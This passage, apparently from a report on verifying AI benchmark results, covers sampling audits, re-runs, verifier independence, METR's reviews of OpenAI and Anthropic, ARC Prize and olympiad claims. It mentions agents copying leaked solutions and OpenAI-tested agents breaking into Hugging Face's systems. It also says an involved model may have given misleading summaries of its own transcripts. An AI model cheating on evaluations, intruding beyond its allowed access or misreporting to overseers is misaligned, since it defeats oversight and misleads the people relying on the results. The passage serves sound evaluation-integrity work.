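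This distinction lets the organizer respond without punishing anyone. If a transcript shows that an agent copied a leaked solution, the organizer can remove the credit without accusing anyone, as long as it checks every other entry for the same copying. It can also remove the faulty task for everyone.

Penalizing the company behind the agent requires more evidence, because an agent may cheat without its maker's knowledge or even against instructions. The investigator would need evidence that people were involved, such as an answer key stored in the agent's code, messages about leaked tasks, or a login to the scoring system. If the suspicious pattern is in the corrections, the organizer's staff are under suspicion, so someone else must investigate.

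### When only the organizer has the data

Duggan and Levitt could study sumo without help from the sport's officials because bout results are public. Jacob and Levitt needed the Chicago school district's cooperation to get pupils' answers and run the retest.

If only the organizer holds the scoring data, it can block these tests in the same way. If the hosting company published only final scores, outsiders could run only the first of the five tests, which is the least sensitive. If it also published the verdict on each task and which tasks were hidden, they could run the fourth. The other three need outputs, transcripts and the correction log.

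The company could also skew a test while appearing to cooperate. It could leave failed runs out of the files, supply summaries instead of full transcripts, or choose comparison entries that make its customer look normal. It could also test the runner-up in five ways and the customer in only one. To prevent this, the rules should require that the same tests and thresholds apply to all 40 entries and that every result be published, including those of tests that found nothing. Whoever runs the tests should get the files from the outside custodian and choose the comparison entries without the company's help.

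## Having an independent party check the results

Once an outside custodian holds the records, the hosting company in the invented contest can let a verifier check them. As with its other rules, the company should decide before the first scored run what the verifier will check, how many results it will read, who will do the work, who will pay and what access the verifier will get.

### Re-scoring and re-running

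Re-scoring means running the scorer again on stored outputs, while re-running means having the agent attempt the tasks again. If the scorer is a program, re-scoring the winner's 500 repairs should reproduce the company's verdicts exactly. Any difference needs an explanation, such as an altered verdict, a changed version of the scorer, or a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

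Re-scoring can't reveal whether there were unpublished extra runs or whether a person wrote one of the repairs. Re-running the agent can provide evidence of either, because an agent that had luck or help will usually do worse the next time. But re-running costs more, its results vary by chance, and it may be impossible if the agent's maker has changed or withdrawn the model.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria when comparing models, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A verifier checking a published score should therefore copy the organizer's harness and settings. A lower score on a different harness would not refute the claim, as ARC Prize's two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra showed.

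Running a faulty scorer twice only repeats its mistakes, so people also need to check the scorer. The Network recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. In the invented contest, a program could re-score all 20,000 outputs. But if a programmer needs half an hour to judge one repair, judging them all would take 10,000 hours, so the verifier has to choose a sample.

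### How many results to read

Suppose k of N results are false and the verifier reads n of them, chosen at random. The chance of missing every false result is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies this formula to one agent's 500 results.

| False results among 500 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
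| 1 | 475 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 25 | 56 |
| 50 | 28 |

The verifier should set k to the smallest number of false results that would change the outcome. In the invented contest, that number is ten, the winner's lead.

A false verdict can add to the winner's lead only if it is a pass for the winner or a failure for the runner-up. Suppose the winner passed 350 of 500 tasks and the runner-up passed 340. The verifier then needs to sample only from the winner's 350 passes and the runner-up's 160 failures. If ten of those 510 verdicts are false, checking 131 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

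These figures hold only if readers recognize every false result they check. If they notice only 80% of them, 129 checks give about a 90% chance of catching at least one of ten false results, instead of 95%. Some results could still be false even if the checks find none, but if there were ten or more, the checks would probably have caught at least one.

Nobody at the company should be able to predict the sample, so the custodian must lock the records before anyone draws it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public version of this check. The people who run the tests would commit to hashes of the tasks and answers in advance, then reveal a random subset for others to examine. But an organizer can't reuse tasks it has revealed, and 129 tasks would be more than a quarter of the 500. If a verifier reads them in confidence instead, the whole set stays usable.

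Checking a random sample may not remove all suspicion. The runner-up has a strong reason to look for errors, so the rules could let it choose 20 more tasks for the verifier to read. The verifier should report the results for those tasks separately, because they are not a random sample.

### A stopping rule from election audits

Some American states check election results with a method that Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. They keep sampling until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit, for example 5%, is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand.

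The verifier in the invented contest could use a simple version of this rule. It reads 131 of the 510 verdicts and stops if all are correct. If it finds an error in the winner's favour, it reads all 510. If the winner's lead is entirely false, at least ten of the 510 verdicts are wrong, and the chance that the sample misses all of them is below 5%. Real election audits use formulas that allow for a few errors without requiring a full count.

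The other entries need less checking. An entry that had 180 failures and finished 30 tasks behind the winner could have lost first place through false failures only if at least 30 of the 180 were wrong. Reading 16 of those failures would be enough to meet the same limit.

Sampling saves much less work here than in an election. Suppose a candidate leads by two percentage points among a million ballots. Miscounting one of the loser's ballots for the winner changes the lead by two votes, so at least 10,000 ballots would have to be wrong to erase the lead. If about 300 randomly chosen ballots had all been counted correctly, the audit could stop. The verifier of the invented contest has to read a quarter of the relevant verdicts, and may as well read them all if the stakes are high.

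An election audit depends on paper ballots that voters marked or could inspect. An agent's output has no voter to check the record, so an audit of contest results is only as reliable as the stored copies. It also can't show that the tasks were fair or that nobody leaked them.

### When a new run gives a different score

Suppose the hosting company reports that the winner solved 70% of the 500 tasks, and the verifier runs the agent again and gets 66%. A simple calculation treats every task in both runs as an independent trial. The standard error of the difference is

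√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. On this calculation, the new run does not contradict the claim.

But the calculation favors the company, because it allows for as much variation as if the verifier had drawn 500 new tasks. Scores vary less when the tasks are the same, since an agent solves some of them every time and others never. In the earlier example, the agent's total had a standard deviation of 5 tasks. Two runs of that agent would differ by 20 tasks or more only about 0.5% of the time, so a fall from 70% to 66% would deserve an investigation.

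The verifier can find out which calculation fits better by running the agent several times and measuring how much its score varies. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) calls for every score to come with a confidence interval and enough records for others to reproduce it. The organizer should also explain whether the interval applies to repeat runs on the same tasks or to performance on new ones.

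The winner's score will probably fall a little in any case, because coming first out of 40 usually takes some luck. The verifier should therefore re-run the runner-up too and compare the new scores. With four new runs of each agent, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages would be about 3.5 tasks, compared with 7 for single runs. A real ten-task lead would then be easy to distinguish from chance. The re-runs would take 4,000 task attempts, a fifth as many as the original contest.

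If the new score is much lower, the verifier should first look for a changed model, a missing setting or an overloaded server. When Epoch AI got a lower score for o3, the cause was unclear because several conditions had changed at once.

### Who can act as verifier

The standard ISO/IEC 17020 (2012) covers inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065 (2012) covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. All three standards require these bodies to look for risks to their impartiality and to remove or reduce any they find.

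| Standard | Main rules on impartiality |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020, inspection | A Type A body takes no part in designing, making, supplying, owning or using the things it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organization. A Type C body may belong to such an organization and also inspect for outsiders, with safeguards between the roles. |
| ISO/IEC 17025, testing | Managers must commit to impartiality and must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise it. A company's own laboratory can qualify. |
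| ISO/IEC 17065, certification | The body may not make or supply what it certifies, or act as a consultant to its clients. The people who evaluate a product may not also decide whether to certify it. A group or process that balances different interests must help protect impartiality. |

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is therefore evidence that a laboratory is competent and manages the pressures on it, but not that it has no stake in the result. The verifier of the invented contest should meet the stricter Type A conditions, which rule out any unit of the hosting company and anyone who built, sells or uses an entered agent. It should also follow the certification rule by having one person check the results and another decide whether they support the ranking.

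None of the three standards prohibits a client from paying the body that checks it. They treat payment as a risk to manage, but don't establish how well that risk can be managed.

### Who pays

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

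The trial covered 473 plants for two years, and about half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system. That system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut the most.

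Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this trial is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of sponsored and unsponsored drug studies. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more accurately under the new one, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish violators, a power that a contest verifier doesn't have.

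Credit ratings provide evidence from a different market. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's, which began charging bond issuers in 1970, with those from Standard & Poor's (S&P), which charged investors until 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that brought higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

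This study shows that ratings changed with who paid for them, but not that the lower ratings were more accurate. The agencies also chose when to change who paid them, so other events in the 1970s could have contributed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the payer's interest affected the ratings, and it is consistent with the results of the Gujarat trial.

The hosting company could copy most of the Gujarat system. Entrants would pay into a fund before the contest, and the custodian would draw the verifier by lot from a list the entrants had approved. The fee would be the same whatever the verifier found, and a second verifier would repeat a fifth of the work without seeing the first one's conclusions. Repeating checks is easier here than in Gujarat because stored outputs, unlike factory emissions, don't change between visits.

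The cost would be modest, at about $32,000, or $800 per entrant. Reading 131 repairs at half an hour each takes about 66 hours, or $9,800 at $150 an hour. Reading 26 of them a second time adds about $2,000, and the 4,000 new agent runs add $20,000 if each costs $5. Finding several qualified verifiers with no stake in an entrant would be harder, because Gujarat already had a pool of approved auditors to draw from and contest organizers don't.

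Two organizations that evaluate AI models have taken opposite approaches to payment. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, normally charges the party it works for a market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation.

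A flat fee stops a client from paying more for a good result, but the client can still hire someone else next time, as the plants in Gujarat could. METR avoids that pressure, but it needs companies to give it access.

### ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize gives its "Verified" label only to scores that it obtains itself on hidden tasks, so a lab can't earn the label with its own run. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set. These tasks have to pass through the labs' servers, so ARC Prize requires the labs not to keep the data and acknowledges that some may leak over time. For its Kaggle contest, it uses a more closely guarded set that only a few trusted people can see.

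Outside teams can also apply. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation reviews a team's open-source code, runs it on the hidden tasks and compares that score with the one on public tasks. It accepts the result if the two scores are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

The last of these limits is weak because it ignores whether a system scored higher on the public or the hidden set. The public tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the hidden ones, so a system that wasn't tuned to the public tasks should do better on the hidden set. Yet a system that was tuned to them could score 14 points lower on the hidden set and still pass. ARC Prize could instead measure the usual gap for systems it trusts and investigate any system whose gap differs greatly from that.

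The main conflict of interest is financial. When ARC Prize launched the programme, it announced donations from five AI labs for the development of ARC-AGI-3. Its policy is to name all donors, give them no access to hidden tasks and not let them edit or delay results. If it tests a model before release, it promises to publish the score within 30 days of the release. Board members and staff must declare any shares in a lab, as well as advisory roles and past or pending jobs there, and must step aside from decisions about that lab.

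Stepping aside deals with one person's interest but not the foundation's, because whoever takes over the decision works for the same foundation, which still needs donations. Having several rival donors helps, because a favour to one would harm the others. The fixed deadline helps more, since outsiders can see whether the foundation keeps to it.

ARC Prize also has an academic panel, which at the launch had four members who were to "audit and validate" the testing method. The current policy names three and describes their work as a high-level review that does not cover every individual result. The panel can therefore catch a bad method but would probably miss a wrong score. ARC Prize is a separate organization from the labs it tests, but nobody separate from ARC Prize routinely checks its scores. It could fill this gap by having a panel member re-score a random sample of stored runs.

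The foundation reports only one run per setting, partly because of cost, so readers can't tell how much a score varies by chance. The policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra scores cost more than that, and the policy doesn't explain the difference. ARC Prize does publish its testing code and replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs, so outsiders can do part of the checking themselves.

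### What METR could see at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews show how the terms of access affect what a verifier can conclude. The reviews concerned safety rather than contest scores, but METR was in a similar position to a contest verifier because the companies held all the records.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

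METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound or how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR could therefore report what the agents did, but its report can't be used to judge how OpenAI handled the incident.

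OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300, which led them to substantially expand and revise their report. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its conclusions would have rested on transcripts selected by the company under review.

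METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It took 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript step that produced each one. From this it estimated that the set covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. A contest verifier could do the same with 100 random requests from the model provider's log. If all 100 appear in the transcripts, probably no more than about 3% of the logged requests are missing.

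The investigators could not run the main model involved, so METR could study records but not repeat the behaviour. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

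The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident. METR caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had given misleading summaries. A contest verifier should not rely only on an entrant's model to read that entrant's transcripts. It could use models from two companies and have a person read a random sample.

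OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where marked in the text.

METR's October review of Anthropic had narrower terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusion but could not check that evidence against Anthropic's records. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

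Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing and asked only for minor changes. But even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because they see only the reviews that the company allowed. If Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have known about it.

Access has since improved. Five days before METR published the October review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. For its November review, METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on that information. METR agreed that catastrophic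 risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

| Check | Who paid | What the checker could use | What the company could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Verified | ARC Prize's donors, including AI labs | Hidden tasks and its own runs of the model | Nothing, under ARC Prize's policy |
| METR on OpenAI, August | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and interviews with researchers | Non-public details, except the general terms |
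| METR on Anthropic, October | METR's donors | One internal report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| METR on Anthropic, November | METR's donors | A private report and other internal data | Non-public details, but not the fact that it had removed some |

The hosting company should offer the verifier terms closer to November's than October's. The verifier would get the files from the custodian, draw its own sample, re-run the top agents and question staff, who would have a week to answer. It would publish its conclusion without needing the company's approval. The company could remove the text of hidden tasks and entrants' trade secrets, but the verifier could report each removal and whether it mattered.

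### Whether verifiers depend on the companies they check

Critics argue that outside evaluators are too close to AI companies to check them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

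*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar case against the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. People move between these organizations, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of this work.

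These ties are conflicts of interest, but they don't show that any evaluator has changed a finding. METR's report on OpenAI contains more direct evidence that dependence on access affected an evaluator's work. In a footnote, METR explains that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would have been different without these concerns.

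METR has also published conclusions that a company would not have wanted. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so that criticism did not end the relationship, but outsiders can't know whether a more damaging finding would have ended it.

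Rules can reduce some of these conflicts if they cover the right relationships. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's own independence standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. ARC Prize's rule is stricter on jobs, since it covers previous and pending employment.

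Banning everyone who has worked at an AI company would leave few qualified reviewers, because few people understand the most advanced models well and many of them have worked at one. A contest can be stricter, because checking software repairs takes good programmers, and most programmers have never worked for any of the 40 entrants. The hosting company could exclude anyone who had worked for an entrant in the past two years, and require the verifier's staff to refuse jobs with entrants for a year afterwards.

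It can also remove most of the verifier's dependence on being given access. AI companies invite METR in and can stop inviting it, but the verifier of the invented contest would get its files from the custodian under rules that all 40 entrants had accepted. The company could appoint each verifier for a single non-renewable term of three contests, so that the verifier would not risk losing the next contract by writing a harsh report. If the company still refused to let the verifier re-run an agent or question staff, the contract should allow the verifier to publish the refusal.

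## Writing the certificate, handling disputes and judging a claim

Most readers will see only a few words about the verifier's work, on a web page or a launch slide. The certificate should let them find out what earned the score, who checked it and what went unchecked.

### What a certificate needs to state

A model's name isn't enough to identify the system that produced a score. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (*IB²*, 2026) ran the same model weights on the same 128 office tasks through three hosting services and got scores of 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27. The first service accepted only four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (pieces of words), an eighth of its advertised limit. They ran the tasks only once on each service, so chance could explain some of the gap between the second and third scores, but it is unlikely to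 explain the 36-point gap between the first and second.

Stenstrom and colleagues therefore attribute a score to the whole system. They record the model, the hosting service, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the limits on input and output, the tools, the required answer format and the harness. A certificate for an agent should include the same details, with "unknown" for anything the model's maker won't disclose.

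The certificate also needs to state the number of attempts and the spending limit, since a score that costs $50 a task may be useless to a customer who can pay $1. Its section on human help should cover what people wrote into the agent's instructions beforehand and anything they did during the run.

The certificate should give separate margins of error for another run on the same tasks and for new tasks of the same kind.

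A certificate needs an expiry date. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a formula that gives old scores less weight over time, but a date is easier to understand. Once the certificate expires, nobody should advertise the result as current, but expiry doesn't mean the result was wrong.

### A certificate for the invented contest

Suppose the hosting company's largest customer entered Agent A, which finished ten tasks ahead of Agent B. The certificate could read as follows.

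| Item | Text of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Result | Agent A and Agent B share first place among 40 entries. Agent A solved 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and Agent B solved 340 (68%). The rules treat a gap of 14 tasks or fewer as a tie. |
| Versions | Agent A 3.1 with Model M (April 20 version) and Agent B 2.4 with Model N (March 9 version), both at high reasoning effort. Customers can use both. |
| Harness | Contest harness 1.2 on the host's machines, with no internet access except to the model's provider. |
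| Tasks | 500 hidden software repairs, 300 in Python and 200 in Java. |
| Attempts and limits | One attempt per task, with a limit of $10 and one hour. The host repeated seven runs after its own machines failed. |
| Uncertainty | A single run usually falls within 10 tasks of the agent's average on this set. For new tasks of the same kind, the margin is about 4 percentage points. |
| Human help | None during the runs. Each entrant wrote its agent's instructions before May 1. |
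| Scoring | The host ran hidden tests on each repair. |
| Checks | The verifier re-scored all 1,000 outputs from the two agents. It read 131 of the 510 verdicts that could have created the lead and found no errors. In four new runs of each agent, the averages were 347 and 343 tasks. |
| Not checked | How many versions each entrant tried before May 1, whether the repairs are secure, and whether the tasks resemble a particular customer's work. |
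| Interests | Agent A's maker is the host's largest customer. A fund paid for by all entrants covered the verifier's fee. |
| Status | Issued August 3. Open to challenge until October 2. Expires February 3. |

The verifier itself should sign the row on checks, so the hosting company can't rewrite it for the launch. The tie still stands after the new runs, because chance alone could easily produce a four-task difference between those averages.

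| Headline | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| "Agent A shares first place in a 40-agent software repair contest" | Yes |
| "Agent A solved 70% of 500 repair tasks in one attempt each" | Yes, with a link to the settings |
| "Agent A beats 39 rivals" | No, because it tied with Agent B |
| "Agent A fixes 70% of software bugs" | No, because the tasks are not a random sample of all bugs |
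| "Independent experts certify Agent A as safe for your code" | No, because nobody tested whether the repairs were secure |

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. Both had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

Google DeepMind had its answers graded by IMO coordinators, the people who mark the pupils' work. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. OpenAI arranged its own grading. According to the company's statement, reposted by Willison, three former IMO medallists marked each proof separately and then agreed unanimously on the scores. OpenAI also announced its result first.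 In a message Willison also reposted, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the IMO's board had asked AI labs to hold off until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim.

The IMO's confirmation was narrower than the phrase "officially graded and certified" suggests. Luong and Lockhart say at the end that it covered the answers but not the system, the process or the model. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar's statement that the IMO could not validate how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google DeepMind did disclose that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on IMO problems.

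The online post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* also raises doubts about the marking. It describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and discuss the marking with each other to keep the marks consistent. The post doesn't name the companies, and Dolinar publicly confirmed Google DeepMind's score, so the post is a reason to ask how the marking was done but not evidence that the marks were wrong.

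Both companies published their proofs, which made the choice of grader less important. A commenter under the post read both companies' answers to three of the problems and expected full marks for all of them. But as far as another commenter knew, neither company had published its prompts, which can reveal a lot about a solution. The first commenter would have called it cheating if the prompt for the fourth problem had contained the number 6.

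An accurate certificate for Google DeepMind would have stated that five written proofs were correct and that the IMO had not examined how the system produced them. OpenAI could have earned the same certificate if it had submitted its proofs.

### Olympiad claims in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) reported a perfect score for its model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, called it the first for an AI model. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also announced full marks for its system Celia, while only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks.

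The procedure seems to have been more formal than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the pupils had taken the exam, and had to submit answers within a time limit. By Xiaohongshu's own account, the rules prohibited human intervention and the IMO's organizers graded its answers. The Standard gives no grading details for Huawei.

Other people ran the published problems themselves. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported 42 points for each of four AI models. Cline, whose software runs AI agents, tested eight models and announced the result under the headline *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. DeepSeek V4 Flash had scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff.

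| Claim | Who ran the model | Who graded the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025: 35 points | Google DeepMind | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI, 2025: 35 points | OpenAI | Three former medallists |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026: 42 points | Xiaohongshu | IMO organizers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| Das, 2026: 42 points for each of four models | Das | Not stated |
| Cline, 2026: 30 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cline | Graders who did not know which model wrote each proof |

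Cline shared records of its runs, so outsiders can examine them. But DeepSeek won no medal in that test, and its score was only one point above the cutoff, so a second run or a stricter grader could put it below. Cline could accurately have said, "DeepSeek scored 30 of 42 in our test."

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) wrote more detailed rules for the AI track at its August 2026 contest in Astana. Under IOAI (2026), people may start a run and restart a failed service, but may not correct the model's answers. Entrants must declare their tools, internet access and human-written prompts, and are expected to publish their costs. Only publicly available models may win medals, because the jury must be able to reproduce the result. A company's private model receives a rank but no award.

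The rules have weaknesses too. Each company that enters may nominate a member of the jury, subject to approval. Sponsors may enter a second model free, while others pay €25,000. IOAI publishes each model's percentile but not its score, so readers can't tell how far apart first and second place were. Medal winners receive a certificate, but the rules say a ranking is not a "certification" of any model. The certificate therefore records a place in the contest and shouldn't be used to show that a model suits a particular job.

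### When anyone can check the result

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so readers need much less trust in the person who announces the proof. Luong and Lockhart explain that at the 2024 IMO, where Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, experts had to translate the problems into such languages and then translate the proofs back.

A company gains publicity from such a proof, but that incentive can't make a false step pass the checker. Readers still have to confirm that the theorem in the file matches the original problem, which is much easier than checking the proof. They also can't tell from the file whether a person helped find the proof, so a claim about the system's ability needs other evidence, just as the 2025 scores did.

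Software repairs fall in between. Anyone with the repair and the tests can run them again, but passing the tests doesn't prove the program is correct. An organizer can publish the tests and outputs when it retires a task, which lets outsiders check old results without spoiling new ones.

### Audits and fair-use rules for computers

Computer makers have advertised benchmark scores for decades, and their industry bodies have rules on who may quote a result and how. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), whose members include AMD, Intel and IBM, sets performance tests for servers and data centres. TPC's *Submission Checklist* requires an independent audit of results on its larger "enterprise" tests. For the simpler "express" tests, a company may instead use a board of TPC members. The board's members know the subject well but may compete with the company they are checking.

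TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, written for an older database test, required a company to file a full report before announcing a result. The result was then "in review" for 60 days, and any member could challenge it during that time. A technical board handled the challenges and the membership confirmed the outcome. The process gave rivals a reason to look for errors and the documents they needed to find them.

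TPC also lets companies use its name only for official results. These must be checked by an auditor or board and come from products that customers can buy within six months. Anyone may run a modified version of a TPC test, but must present it as a non-TPC benchmark.

In January 2021, TPC accused the chip maker Nvidia of breaking these rules. Nvidia had said that its machines "shattered" a data-analysis benchmark and ran 37 times faster than the record holder on one version, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021). Tom's Hardware's *Industry Group Accuses Nvidia of Twisting TPCx-BB Benchmark Results* reports that Nvidia had compared its results on a derived test with other companies' official ones. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with TPC to submit official results. The two sets of numbers had not come from the same test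 under the same checks, though Nvidia's machines may well have been much faster.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes widely used processor benchmarks, has a similar rule. SPEC lets companies compare its scores only with other SPEC scores, and restricts comparisons between results that followed its rules and results that didn't.

SPEC also marks results that it no longer accepts. In 2024, it objected to an Intel compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, because one of its optimizations seemed to target a particular benchmark task. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 results. In the note on one result from December 2022, SPEC explains that it will publish no more results using the optimization and has kept this one "for historical reference"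 (SPEC, 2022).

Tom's Hardware wrote that the optimization "essentially amounts to cheating". SPEC did not call it cheating in its note, and gave a reason that readers can check: it wants to encourage optimizations that help many programs. Keeping the marked result also helps a buyer who relied on it, because a deleted page would leave no trace of the problem. But the 2022 score had been public for more than a year before SPEC added the warning, so a certificate should link to a page with its current status.

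An agent contest can copy most of this. The hosting company could license the contest's name to entrants on condition that they quote the certified score, link to the certificate and disclose when they are comparing that score with one from another harness.

### A benchmark by a company with a stake

Stenstrom and colleagues, who ran the IB² tests, all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. Their benchmark ranks eleven systems from other companies, some of them competitors. They disclose this prominently and say that no precaution can fully remove the conflict.

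The paper's other disclosures are unusually complete. Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 for running the models and took no free credits. None of its own products appears in the ranking, although it originally built the benchmark to test them. An Iterate.ai employee controlled the reserved tasks, and the company has now used them up. The paper withholds the name of one hosting service because that service's terms prohibit benchmarking, and acknowledges that readers can't reproduce the result.

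The paper also reports findings that make its own benchmark look less useful. Four of the seven groups of tasks no longer separate the best systems. First and second place are 0.97 points apart, but with a different selection of similar tasks the gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2.13 to 4.26. The paper therefore treats the top nine systems as one group, whereas a company that wanted only publicity would probably have announced a winner.

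Even with disclosure, readers can't see the tasks, so they can't judge whether designing them around Iterate.ai's products favours systems that work similarly. The ranked companies also had no chance to reply before publication.

The second problem may have affected the last-placed system, which combined two GLM models and scored 41.10. In 23 cases, it gave an answer in the required format but wrapped ordinary sentences around it, and the scorer counted this as a format failure. The rule was public before the runs and applied to everyone, but a more tolerant program could have read most of those answers. Stenstrom and colleagues discuss this openly, but refused to re-score them under a looser rule because they had already seen the results. That was the right decision for the published ranking. If the makers of GLM had seen the rule in advance, they might have adjusted the system or objected.

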